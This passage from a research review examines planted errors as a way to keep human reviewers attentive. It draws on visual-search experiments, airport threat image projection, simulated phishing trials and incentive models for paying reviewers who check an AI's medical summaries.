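Students who met only planted Ts got better at finding Ts but not Os. One possible reason, shown in the middle column, is that the fifty extra trials contained no Os, which made Os a slightly smaller share of what the students saw. The value for an even split is not quite comparable with the others, because Becker and colleagues averaged it over both letters and so had twice as many trials per student.

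To find out how planting works, Becker and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 students in a third experiment. Each screen now had 24 items, and 80% of the planted targets were of one kind. Detection on ordinary trials rose from 68.0% in the control block to 75.6% in the planted block. Three obvious possibilities are that people searched more of the screen, accepted weaker evidence once they looked at an item, or looked at the right items sooner.

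The share of targets that students never looked at fell from 17.8% in the control block to 12.5% in the planted block, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. On trials without a target, they looked at about as many items before giving up (16.5 in the control block and 16.8 in the planted block). The share of targets that they looked straight at and still missed did not change significantly, so there was no clear sign that they accepted weaker evidence. For roughly the first twelve items in the planted block, their eyes went more often to letters that resembled the frequently planted target, such as Qs when the planted targets were mostly Os.

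Students skipped almost a third of each screen, so what they missed depended partly on the order in which they looked. Planting changed that order in favour of the planted kind. However, the rarely planted target also gained somewhat in this experiment, and the two gains did not differ significantly. The evidence that planting helps only the planted kind therefore comes mainly from the second experiment. Longer searching may also contribute, because students took about 5% to 8% longer to answer "no target" in the planted blocks of the other three experiments.

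### Why feedback can help or hurt

Feedback on every trial and feedback on planted trials give opposite impressions of how common targets are. At 2% prevalence, 98 of every 100 messages after ordinary trials confirm that there was no target. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this confirmation strengthens the habit of answering "no". In the scattered version of Becker's first experiment, all 50 messages reported a target, although only a quarter of the trials had one. Anyone who judged prevalence from those messages would have searched as if targets were more common than they were.

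Caruso and colleagues describe experiments with false feedback that support this explanation. Schwark and colleagues told people that some of their correct "no target" answers were misses, and people then found more of the rare targets. Kunar and colleagues exaggerated people's misses in a simulated mammogram task, and people became too ready to report a cancer. In both cases the feedback changed behaviour by giving people false beliefs about the images or their own mistakes.

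If planted targets work by changing beliefs about prevalence, they should help even without feedback. Becker and colleagues tested this in their fourth experiment, in which 81 students searched for Ts and Os and 80% of the planted targets were the same letter. Some students got feedback on planted trials, while others saw nothing to distinguish these trials from the rest. Planting raised detection on ordinary trials from 68.7% to 74.4% overall, and from 70.5% to 78.9% for the frequently planted letter. The gain did not differ significantly between students with and without feedback.

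Becker and colleagues nevertheless recommend feedback, partly because students who received it detected 75.1% of targets, compared with 68.0% for the others. This is weaker evidence than it looks because both figures average over the planted and control blocks, and nobody got feedback in the control block. If feedback had caused the difference, the difference should have been larger in the planted block, but it was not significantly larger. Students who did the planted block first could have carried some of the benefit into the control block, but the group with feedback may also have contained better searchers.

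Their other argument is more persuasive. Without feedback, students missed about 30% of the planted targets, and the ones they missed could not make targets seem more common. The problem would be worse for a hospital reviewer who leaves four in ten summaries unread and so misses half of the planted errors.

By the same reasoning, feedback on ordinary work could also do harm. If the hospital audited every summary and accurately told the reviewer each time that it was fine, the reviewer might still become more reluctant to flag errors. A weekly report of results might do less harm. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback given only after a block of trials, although all six comparisons with such feedback came from a single publication.

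### How many planted errors it takes

In the scattered version of Becker's first experiment, the ordinary trials contained 25 targets and the experimenters planted 50 more. This raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25% and increased the number of screens people had to search by a fifth. Planting errors at this rate would hardly be practical in live oversight. If the hospital reviewer checks 1,000 summaries containing 20 natural errors, reaching 25% prevalence would take about 307 planted errors, or 15 for every natural one.

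The hospital might instead copy the ratio of two planted errors to each natural one, which would mean 40 planted errors and a prevalence of 5.8%. Whether this would work as well depends on how behaviour changes with prevalence, and the evidence on this conflicts.

Across the studies in the meta-analysis, the criterion shift grew by about 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. On that estimate, raising prevalence from 10% to 25% would undo a shift of about 0.8, but raising it from 2% to 5.8% would undo only 0.2, so a modest amount of planting would do little. But Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analyzed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security and found a logarithmic relationship between target frequency and detection rate. Under that relationship, making rare errors three times as common would help about as much at 2% as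 at 10%.

Signal detection theory supports the logarithmic version, at least for a reviewer who adjusts perfectly. The best criterion depends on the logarithm of the odds that an item is correct. Planting two errors for each natural one triples the number of errors without changing the number of correct items, so the best criterion falls by ln(3)/d′ whatever the starting prevalence. In 1,000 summaries with 20 natural errors, it would fall from 1.95 to 1.40 for a reviewer with d′ = 2 who minds misses and false alarms equally. The detection rate would rise from 17% to 35%, and the false alarm rate from about 0.2% to 0.8%. The reviewer would catch three or four more natural errors, but would also have 40 planted errors to check and raise six or seven more false alarms.

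People do not adjust perfectly, and the objects compared in the phone game may have differed in difficulty as well as frequency. So the calculation shows only that a small number of planted errors could be worthwhile. It also assumes that reviewers cannot tell planted errors from natural ones.

Planting very few errors can measure how often people miss rare errors without helping them miss fewer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a study in which researchers slipped 100 test cases, half of them with cancer, into radiologists' normal work at a hospital, with the radiologists' consent. The researchers spread the cases over many months so that cancers would stay about as rare as usual. The radiologists missed about 30% of the planted cancers, more than twice the share they missed when they read the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer.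 Radiologists get only partial feedback in their normal work, so the low-prevalence effect evidently does not need feedback on every case.

### Better discrimination or a looser criterion

Becker and colleagues interpret their results as better discrimination between targets and other objects, because detection rose while the false alarm rate stayed the same. This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis, in which prevalence changed the criterion but did not, on average, change sensitivity.

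The false alarm rates were too low to show whether a change in criterion alone explained the rise in detection. If students in the fourth experiment had a false alarm rate of 1% in the control block, a change in criterion alone that raised detection from 68.7% to 74.4% would raise the false alarm rate to only about 1.5%. With 120 ordinary trials without a target in each block, that is less than one extra false alarm per student. In the first experiment, the standard error of the average false alarm rate was 0.45 percentage points, nearly as large as an increase of that size. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms were too rare for them to calculate d′ or c.

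The eye movements are better evidence for their interpretation because they do not depend on false alarms. A student who looks at the right letters sooner finds more targets without accepting weaker evidence. In signal detection terms, this would count as higher sensitivity for the whole screen, even if the student's ability to recognise a T had not changed.

The criterion matters again when the task is harder. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) looked for an alternative to the Australian practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram. They had one person search each image and used the time saved to plant many extra targets with feedback, which raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%. They told the searchers about the planted targets and why they were there, since a hospital could not deceive its radiologists. In the comparison condition, two people searched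 each image and there were no planted targets. In both conditions, other people reviewed some of the searchers' decisions.

When the targets were Ts, planting probably raised both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and there was weak evidence that it improved sensitivity. In a second experiment, the targets were blurred, tumour-like discs that were easy to confuse with the background. Detection probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe had hoped to move on to a clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one.

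Each experiment had only 14 searchers, and the conditions differed in how many people searched each image as well as in planting. Even so, the contrast fits the theory. A looser criterion adds almost no false alarms when targets are easy to recognise once seen, because few other objects resemble them, but any gain in detecting hard-to-recognise targets brings more false alarms. The hospital should expect both outcomes. A reviewer can plainly see that a dose is wrong by comparing it with the record, but whether a summary has played down a symptom is a matter of judgement, and a reviewer who has become readier to flag will send back more summaries that were fine.

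### Bursts of targets and artificial signals

Becker's grouped trials follow an experiment that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007. According to Chen and Howe, people in that experiment searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage at 2% prevalence without feedback. At intervals, the experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half of which had a target, and gave feedback on these. The miss rate was then no higher for rare targets than for frequent ones. People also raised more false alarms, so sensitivity stayed about the same. The number of planted targets was again very large, at about 200, compared with 20 targets in the ordinary images.

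Wolfe and colleagues tried seven interventions, including slower responses and searching in pairs, but only the bursts increased detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Chen and Howe report that in later studies of newly trained airport screeners and of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, bursts improved sensitivity as well as loosening the criterion. In the airport study, the screeners searched three sets of bags with few weapons, then one with many, then a final set with few. Their better detection carried over to the final set, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

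However, Chen and Howe estimate that the benefit lasts only a few dozen trials, which is why they planted targets throughout. A hospital reviewer who began the day with a burst of faulty summaries might lose the benefit before the first break.

The 2007 work also suggests how closely planted errors must resemble natural ones. When people were looking for any tool, frequent tools of one kind helped them find a rare tool of another. When they were looking for guns and water bottles, bottles on 44% of the images did not help them find guns on 1%. Becker and colleagues note that the planted guns and knives in the bursts were different from those in the ordinary images, and planting still helped. A planted error apparently need not copy a natural one, provided that the two look alike or people think of them as the same kind of thing. The Os and Ts that served as two kinds of target in Becker's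 experiments shared no features. Becker and colleagues leave open whether a mixture of guns, knives and bombs would help people find weapons in general.

Artificial signals were used earlier in vigilance research, where signals appear only briefly. In one two-hour monitoring task with 82 students, real signals made up 2% of events and artificial signals 8%. Artificial signals identical to the real ones improved detection of the real ones, but there were four artificial signals for every real one.

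In vigilance research, Szalma, Hancock and colleagues (2006) found that people's sensitivity improved when they received feedback on correct detections, or on detections, misses and false alarms together, but not when they received feedback on misses alone or false alarms alone. A scheme that contacts supervisors only when they miss a planted error may therefore not improve their sensitivity. Becker and colleagues consider feedback on missed targets especially important, but in their task the target stayed on the screen, circled in red, so people could learn what they had overlooked. People learn much less from being told about a signal that has already vanished. Diaz and Hancock point out in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance* that researchers have not settled whether feedback in vigilance tasks works by informing people or by motivating them.

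### From letters and luggage to automated work

Two findings seem likely to apply to people who supervise automation. How common people think errors are affects how readily they report one, and planting errors helps mainly with the kind planted. The Berlin simulator experiments found a similar limit, as people who had experienced missed alarms in training got no better at catching a false diagnosis. Because the same limit appeared among students viewing letters on a screen and engineering students working with a life-support system, it is less likely to be specific to either task.

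The eye-movement explanation is harder to apply to medical summaries, because a reviewer does not find a wrong dose by its shape. But a reviewer does choose what to check first, and someone who keeps finding planted dosage errors may check the doses and stop before reaching the allergies. In Becker's second experiment, detection of the unplanted target did not measurably fall, so there is no evidence yet that planting one kind of error makes people miss others. However, the students had only two kinds of target to look for, and a reviewer of medical summaries has many more.

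Checking a summary against a record is also more like comparing two faces than finding a letter, and planting targets has been less successful in face comparison. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) had people judge whether the photograph on an identity card matched another photograph. When only 10% of the cards were false, people accepted a larger share of the false ones than when false cards were more common, and security professionals did so as much as anyone else. From earlier work, Weatherford and colleagues conclude that bursts of false cards, warnings and extra time had all failed to prevent a bias towards accepting cards. Their first experiment had only 24 professionals, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for them. Still, these findings weaken any assumption that what works in letter searches and luggage screening will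 work wherever errors are rare.

The biggest difference is that a supervisor of automation sees the machine's assessment as well as the item. Caruso and colleagues, citing work by Kunar and colleagues, list computer-aided detection and AI cues among the influences on the low-prevalence effect, but the planting experiments described above gave searchers no such cues. With an aid, whoever plants an error must also decide what result the aid will appear to have given for it. If the hospital's AI marks doubtful summaries and every planted error carries a mark, the reviewer will learn to follow the marks but will learn nothing about unmarked summaries.

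The marks also divide the work into two streams with very different prevalence. Suppose the AI marks 50 of 1,000 summaries, and these include 18 of the 20 errors. More than a third of the marked summaries have an error, but only two of the 950 unmarked ones do. If people track prevalence separately for each stream, as they seem to do for each kind of target, planting errors among the marked summaries would not reduce omission errors, so the planted errors would have to go among the unmarked ones. Two planted errors for each natural one would mean four in 950, so a reviewer who checks 50 unmarked summaries a day would see a planted error about once a week.

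## What airport screening and phishing tests show about planting errors in live work

For more than twenty years, airports have planted false targets in a few of every hundred bags during live screening, a method called threat image projection. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace its principle to 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it for people monitoring radar and for industrial inspectors. Many employers similarly send their staff fake scam emails. Both practices have produced large datasets on people doing their real jobs, but these people mostly check bags and emails rather than an automated system's output.

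### How threat image projection works

An airport screener looks at the X-ray image of a bag or tray, often for only about six seconds according to Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. The screener then either clears it or rejects it, and colleagues usually search rejected bags by hand. Projection adds the following steps, which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, and Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe:

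1. For about 1% to 4% of bags, the software picks a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat and merges it into the image of the real bag at a random position.
2. The screener, who does not know which bags have a projection, clears the bag or presses a button to report a prohibited item.
3. If the screener presses the button, a message immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If the screener does not report a projected item in time, a message reports the miss.
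4. The software records the hit or miss.
5. After a hit, the screener inspects the same bag again without the fictional item, because the bag could also contain a real one.

Low scores have consequences. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate to take extra training and pass an image test before they return to the X-ray screen, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

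Screeners of checked luggage often work out of sight of the bags, so the software can test them with a complete stored image of a bag that isn't there. Staff can inspect these images beforehand and remove bad ones. They can also include images of harmless bags to measure how often each screener raises a false alarm.

Airports use projection to make threats appear more often, to give screeners feedback and to measure how well they detect threats. A scheme could succeed at one of these and fail at the others, and there is much better evidence that projection measures detection than that it improves it.

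### Whether projection helps screeners find real threats

Laboratory work with professional screeners supports the idea that they report threats more readily when threats are more frequent. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), 71 screeners inspected X-ray images for an hour on two occasions. Threats appeared in an eighth of the images in one session and half in the other. Screeners had higher detection and false alarm rates when threats were common, which suggests that they needed less evidence to report one.

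The experimenters told the screeners the prevalence in advance, but its full effect appeared only with experience. Buser (2023) explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that after the first 20 minutes, false alarms rose when threats were common and fell when they were rare. Screeners evidently adjusted more to the threats they met than to the prevalence they had been told. This favours planting threats over merely announcing them, just as experiencing a failure had more effect than a warning in the Berlin simulator.

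The experiment also exposed a problem with d′, the usual measure of sensitivity. By that measure, screeners became better at telling threats from harmless items when threats were rare, even though they also spent less time on each image. Buser considers this implausible and attributes it to the assumption that the evidence from bags with and without threats varies equally. The alternative measure, written d<sub>a</sub>, drops that assumption:

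d<sub>a</sub> = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(detection rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the evidence from harmless bags divided by that from bags with threats. The experimenters estimated s at 0.65; at s = 1 the formula gives d′. Suppose planting errors raises a reviewer's detection rate from 69% to 84% and the false alarm rate from 4% to 16%. With s = 0.65, d<sub>a</sub> hardly changes, but d′ falls from about 2.2 to 2.0. A hospital that relied on d′ could wrongly conclude that planting errors had made its reviewers worse at telling errors from correct work.

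Even the lower prevalence in this experiment, 12.5%, was about four times the 2.9% target for projection at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when threats go from almost never appearing to appearing in three bags in a hundred. One simulation of camera surveillance comes closer to real rarity. When only two threats appeared in two hours, participants missed about 45% of them, but the error rate dropped to 25% when threats were more frequent, according to a Carnegie Mellon University release (2013). However, that task used moving video, whereas a bag stays on the screen until the screener decides.

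The decisive study would compare airports, or periods, with and without projection on how often screeners catch real threats or the items that auditors carry through checkpoints in covert tests. No published study appears to have done this. Buser and colleagues gathered all their data with projection running, as did Hofer and Schwaninger. Many countries require projection by law, so airports there cannot simply switch it off for an experiment.

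Sample size is another obstacle. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found the prohibited item in 79% of covert tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 74% to 79%, researchers would need about 1,100 covert tests with projection and as many without it. The airport produced 1,184 usable tests in four years, so the experiment would take more than seven years there. Several airports working together could finish sooner, and they could compare projection in 1% of bags with projection in 4%, without switching it off anywhere.

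### What screeners learn from the messages

Projection gives screeners feedback when they catch or miss a planted threat and when they report something in an ordinary bag, but not when they correctly clear one. This avoids the repeated "no target" confirmations that Caruso and colleagues suspect make searchers stricter. Feedback on catches matters because Szalma and colleagues found that feedback on misses alone did not improve sensitivity in vigilance tasks.

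Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that regular feedback should also motivate screeners, but they draw on research about work motivation in general. None of the airport studies here compared projection with and without feedback messages, so it is unclear whether the messages add anything to the effect of seeing more threats. In Becker's letter searches, the gain from planted targets did not depend significantly on feedback.

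The messages may also mislead screeners who meet threats only through projection. Buser and colleagues, citing earlier work by Schwaninger, warn that these screeners may take "no projection here" to mean that the bag is safe. This is most dangerous when the screener has just reported a real bomb. Procedure requires a search of the bag, but a screener who has never seen such an alarm turn out to be real has little reason to take the search seriously. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to keep running covert tests, in which the threat is physically in the bag. *Simulating for real* (Walter, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) proposes a gentler version called security drills, which embed covert training cases in live work and let officers reflect on them afterwards.

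Detection of projected threats rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied. Projection may not explain the rise, because the screeners also gained experience and training and may have come to recognise the stored images. Each of the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images, which showed roughly 250 objects from four angles. A screener who saw the average number of projections, 345 every six months, would have seen each object about five or six times in four years. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year, which would slow this learning but not stop it. The American screening agency described a much larger library, with tens of thousands of images, in *Covert Testing*, a page archived in 2012.

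### How well the scores measure detection

A screener's detection rate depends partly on luck, because some screeners get easier images than others. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in performance. To estimate it, researchers split each person's results into two sets and check how closely the two sets of scores agree across people. A reliability of 1 means that none of the differences are due to chance, and 0 means that all of them are.

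Hofer and Schwaninger found that screeners' detection rates were much more consistent for checked luggage than for cabin bags. For 333 cabin screeners, the correlation between detection rates on odd and even days was 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven. Correlations between successive periods were somewhat higher, up to 0.58. For 74 screeners of checked luggage, the odd-even correlation was 0.70 with one month of data and 0.94 with 16.

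The cabin images were so easy that nearly everyone scored highly and scores varied little. The cabin software also put each threat in an unpredictable position in whatever bag came next, which made scores depend more on luck. The checked-luggage images were harder, and each bomb always appeared in the same place in the same stored bag.

More data can make up for some of this noise. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a new reliability of

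kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Buser and colleagues checked this prediction against 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 cabin screeners, and it fitted the data well. They then calculated how many projections each screener would have to see for a reliable score. Test researchers commonly accept a reliability of 0.7 for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual.

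| Reliability wanted | Projections needed, first half-year | Projections needed, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The numbers doubled because the screeners' scores moved closer together as average detection rose to around 90%. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw too few projections for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, and none saw enough for 0.9. If an airport had used these scores to decide which screeners must retrain, its choices would have depended partly on chance.

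If the hospital planted errors in 3% of summaries, and its reviewers differed as much as the screeners did in the first half-year, each reviewer would have to check about 5,300 summaries before their score was reliable enough to justify retraining. Planting harder errors would help more than planting more easy ones, since an error that everyone catches doesn't help distinguish better reviewers from worse ones.

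A reliable score could still measure only skill at spotting projections. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with results from the covert tests, in which auditors carried real guns, knives, imitation bombs or other prohibited items through the checkpoint. They adjusted for the type of item, the difficulty of the test and the checkpoint. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.46 times the odds of passing a covert test, equivalent to a detection rate of about 85% rather than the average 79%.

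This is useful evidence that projection scores distinguish better screeners from worse ones. Earlier evidence was mixed. Mitroff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between projection and covert-test scores in one data set and none in another. But screeners detected a larger share of projected threats than of threats in the covert tests, so a screener who catches 90% of projected threats will probably catch a smaller share of real ones. The link between the two scores also does not show that projection improves detection, because people who are good at finding threats would do well on both tests anyway.

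Cabin systems also cannot measure false alarms properly. The software counts every report on a bag without a projection as a false alarm, even if the screener correctly reported a real prohibited item or an oversized liquid. In Hofer and Schwaninger's data, the rate of such reports ranged from 0% to 19% between screeners, and some may have scored high simply because they rejected more bags. A hospital should have someone verify a sample of the summaries that reviewers flag, because otherwise reviewers could raise their scores by flagging almost everything.

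Projection has proved useful for comparing groups or conditions, which requires less precision than making decisions about individuals. European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes for fear that vigilance will decline. Buser reports that Meuter and Lacherez used projection data from an international airport to test how detection changed over sessions of up to 30 minutes. Detection fell by two percentage points, and only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute. In Buser's own four-month field study, screeners worked for up to an hour, and detection again fell with time only when the workload was high. Both studies needed planted threats to measure detection because real threats are too rare.

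### When a planted threat looks planted

Projection can improve the search for real threats only if the planted ones resemble them. In their 2022 study of realism, Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from 14 machines at a European airport. The screeners judged that 24% of the images contained a visible artefact, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. They judged 26% to show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Some images had both faults, and 34% had at least one.

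The software did much worse with loose objects in a tray than with packed bags. Screeners found at least one fault in 65% of the tray images but only 8% of the bag images. A crowded bag gives the software more places where a threat looks natural, and its overlapping contents hide mistakes.

These figures probably overstate what screeners notice at work. The researchers had taught the raters about artefacts for an hour, and the raters could display a red frame around the threat. When asked simply whether an image looked artificial, they agreed for only 14% of images. But the ratings may also have missed some faults, because raters could report only those they were aware of, and few screeners have seen enough real bombs to know how one should look.

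Artefacts could harm both purposes of projection. A screener who learns to look for objects at odd angles practises a search that will not find a carefully packed bomb. Scores would also be too high and rank people partly by how well they had learned the signs of a projection. Planted letters in Becker's experiments mainly helped people find the same kind of letter, so a screener trained on recognisable fakes might improve mainly at finding fakes.

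In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) measured the damage by showing 83 other screeners the same 600 images, with and without the threats. Threats at an odd angle were easier to find. Threats that seemed to pass through another object were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener must notice the threat before seeing that its position is wrong. From these results, the researchers estimated that removing every odd angle would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

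The estimate comes from a statistical model of existing images. Artefacts in these images tend to occur in simpler bags, so the estimate depends on how well the model separates the effect of artefacts from that of bag simplicity. Still, artefacts probably don't explain most of the airport's 88% detection rate, since only about one image in six had an odd angle. Bag simplicity mattered far more, as detection fell by about ten percentage points when the researchers left out images with simple bags.

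Planting an error in a short, tidy summary may therefore be a greater problem for the hospital than making the error slightly clumsy. Natural errors may be more common in long records with many drugs, so planted errors should be more common there too. But the hospital should still plant some in simple summaries, as Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend for simple bags, so that reviewers do not learn to ignore those summaries.

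### Fake scam emails at work

Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to reveal a password or open a harmful link. In simulated phishing, an employer sends its staff harmless imitations and records who clicks. Staff who click usually see a page that explains what they missed.

The largest recent trial found little benefit from such pages. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten different simulated phishing emails. They randomly assigned employees to receive one of several kinds of training after a click, or none. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those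 who had taken it long before.

About three-quarters of visits to the training page lasted a minute or less. People who completed an interactive version were less likely to fall for later phishing emails, but they had chosen to finish it and may have been more careful to begin with.

An earlier trial had even less favourable results. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and found that showing people a training page after they clicked could make them more susceptible to later phishing emails. They suggest that the page may have given employees a false sense of security.

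Neither result shows that planted emails are useless. In the Californian trial, the group without training received the same ten emails as everyone else, so the comparison tests only the lesson that follows a mistake. Any benefit from the emails themselves would be the same in every group. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study from the Swiss team behind the 2022 trial, Lain, Jost and colleagues concluded that simulated phishing works mainly by periodically reminding people of the threat, rather than through the training content, which employees seldom read. The phishing trials therefore leave the same gap as the airport screening evidence, because they do not compare people who regularly meet planted threats with people who never do.

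Planted errors probably also have a weaker effect in an office than at a checkpoint. Employees received only ten planted emails in eight months, while an average screener, at the rate in Buser's data, would see about 460 projected threats in that time. If an employee receives 50 emails a day, about one in 800 is planted, which can hardly change anyone's sense of how common phishing is.

Phishing tests also give one-sided feedback. An employee who clicks gets a lesson, but one who recognises the email and deletes it may never learn that it was a test. An airport screener gets a message whether they catch or miss the planted item. Employers could come closer to this by thanking people who report a planted email, if the email program has a reporting button.

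The most important difference may be that checking is the screener's job. A screener must decide about every bag, but an employee opens emails to do other work and may judge the sender only in passing. This resembles the flight simulations, where complacency appeared when people divided their attention between tasks. A hospital reviewer who only checks summaries is closer to the screener, while a doctor who approves them between appointments is closer to the employee.

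An employee who never opens a simulated phishing email passes the test without detecting anything, whereas a doctor who approves a planted error unread is counted as having missed it. Planted errors in summaries therefore measure inattention better than simulated phishing does, but the hospital would still need to control how hard they are to spot. In the Californian trial, fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about an email password, while about 31% fell for one about holiday policy. An employer that sent the holiday message first and the password message last could report a large improvement even if nobody had learned anything.

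## Paying reviewers to catch planted errors

The hospital could also pay its reviewer to be careful, but paying for accurate summaries would give the reviewer little reason to check them. Suppose the hospital pays $1 for every summary that is accurate after review, and 2% of the AI's summaries contain an error. A reviewer who approves everything unread earns $98 per hundred summaries, and one who corrects every error earns $100. Few people would check a hundred summaries against the records for an extra $2, and the extra shrinks as the AI improves.

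Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human–AI contracting paradox. According to the school's own publication, Knowledge at Wharton, they argue that the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A rational firm may then delay using a better AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. It may do any of these even when a person and the better AI together would give the best results. This is a new case of an older problem in economics. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, asked how a contract can motivate someone to detect other people's failings when doing so takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor sees.

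### Why paying for accuracy fails

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyze the problem with a model that has four basic quantities:

- p is the probability that the AI's output is wrong.
- e is the reviewer's effort on an item, from 0 (approving it unread) to 1 (checking it as carefully as possible).
- q(e) is the probability that the reviewer corrects the output if it is wrong. It rises with effort, with diminishing returns, and reaches 1 at full effort.
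- c(e) is the cost of that effort to the reviewer, in the same units as pay. It rises with effort, and never more slowly as effort increases.

The AI makes an error with probability p, and a reviewer who exerts effort e catches it with probability q(e), so an output is correct after review with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). The employer cannot observe effort and cannot charge the reviewer money. The reviewer knows p and the payment rule, and chooses the effort that maximizes expected pay minus the cost of effort.

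Suppose the employer pays R for each correct output. The reviewer will add effort until the last bit of it costs as much as it earns:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

The primes denote rates of increase. In the simplest case, q(e) = e, c(e) = e²/2, and the reviewer is risk-neutral, meaning they value an uncertain payment at its average. The equation then becomes e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.8, at which the reviewer corrects 80% of the AI's errors, the employer must pay 80 per correct output when p = 0.01 and 800 when p = 0.001.

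The effort costs the reviewer only 0.32. At p = 0.01, a reviewer who approves everything unread earns 79.20 per item on average, and an effort of 0.8 raises this to 79.84, so the employer is paying the reviewer almost entirely for the AI's accuracy.

Yin and colleagues prove two general versions of this result. The first covers risk-neutral reviewers and linear payment rules, such as a fixed sum for each correct output. If W is the pay for an item and E[W] its average, sustaining any given level of effort requires

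E[W] ≥ C/p

The second covers every rule that depends only on which outputs were correct, provided that an extra correct output never reduces pay:

E[W] ≥ μ⁻¹(C × log(1/p))

C is a positive constant that depends on the desired effort and can differ between the two results. The function μ gives the value the reviewer places on a sum of money, and μ⁻¹ is its inverse. Both bounds grow without limit as p approaches zero, but the second grows much more slowly. For a risk-neutral reviewer, reducing p from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the first bound by 10 and the second by 1.5.

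Spot checks of ordinary items do not solve the problem, because the AI is nearly always right on those items too. If the employer checks a random 5% of outputs and pays only for the correct ones, it must pay the reviewer 1,600 for each at p = 0.01, and average pay is the same as before. Items with a known answer, which labelling companies call gold questions, have the same weakness if the AI usually gets them right. Paying two reviewers for agreeing with each other also fails, because both can copy the AI.

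### A bonus for planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors, which they call sentinel tasks, and paying reviewers to catch them. The employer deliberately makes the AI's answer to each item wrong with probability ρ. The employer must already know the right answer, so the hospital would need summaries that someone has already checked. A reviewer who corrects a planted error receives a bonus b. The reviewer knows ρ and b but not which items have a planted error.

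The average bonus per item is ρ × b × q(e), so the reviewer adds effort until

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

In the simple case, this gives e = ρb, so effort doesn't depend on the AI's error probability. With planted errors in 5% of items and a bonus of 16, effort is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, and the average bonus is 0.05 × 16 × 0.8 = 0.64 per item, whether the AI makes one error in a hundred or one in a million. Planted errors may also help by making errors seem more common, but the model leaves this out.

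The cost of catching each natural error still rises as natural errors become rarer. Of 1,000 items, 950 have no planted error, and at p = 0.01 these contain 9.5 natural errors on average, of which the reviewer corrects 7.6. The bonuses total 640, or about 84 per natural error corrected. At p = 0.001, the reviewer corrects only 0.76 natural errors for the same 640, or about 842 each. Planting errors makes it affordable to keep a reviewer attentive, but the employer must still decide whether the remaining natural errors are harmful enough to justify the expense.

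The scheme also lets a reviewer in a yes-or-no task profit by reversing every answer the AI gives. This would correct every planted error with no effort and earn 0.80 per item, but at p = 0.01 it would make 99% of the ordinary answers wrong. An honest reviewer earns 0.64, of which 0.32 only compensates for effort. Yin and colleagues exclude this strategy by assuming that reviewers change an output only if it is wrong, so their model has no false alarms. In practice, the hospital would have to check a sample of the reviewer's changes and reduce the bonus for each false alarm it found.

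### Fines, bounties and flawless batches

Other payment rules, such as fining the reviewer for missed errors, also avoid the enormous cost of paying for accuracy. In the simple case at p = 0.01, the employer could pay 0.48 per item and charge 80 for every missed error. The reviewer would again choose an effort of 0.8, and the average fine would be 0.16 per item, leaving 0.32 to cover the cost of effort. But one missed error would cancel the pay for 167 items, and at p = 0.001 the fine would have to be 800.

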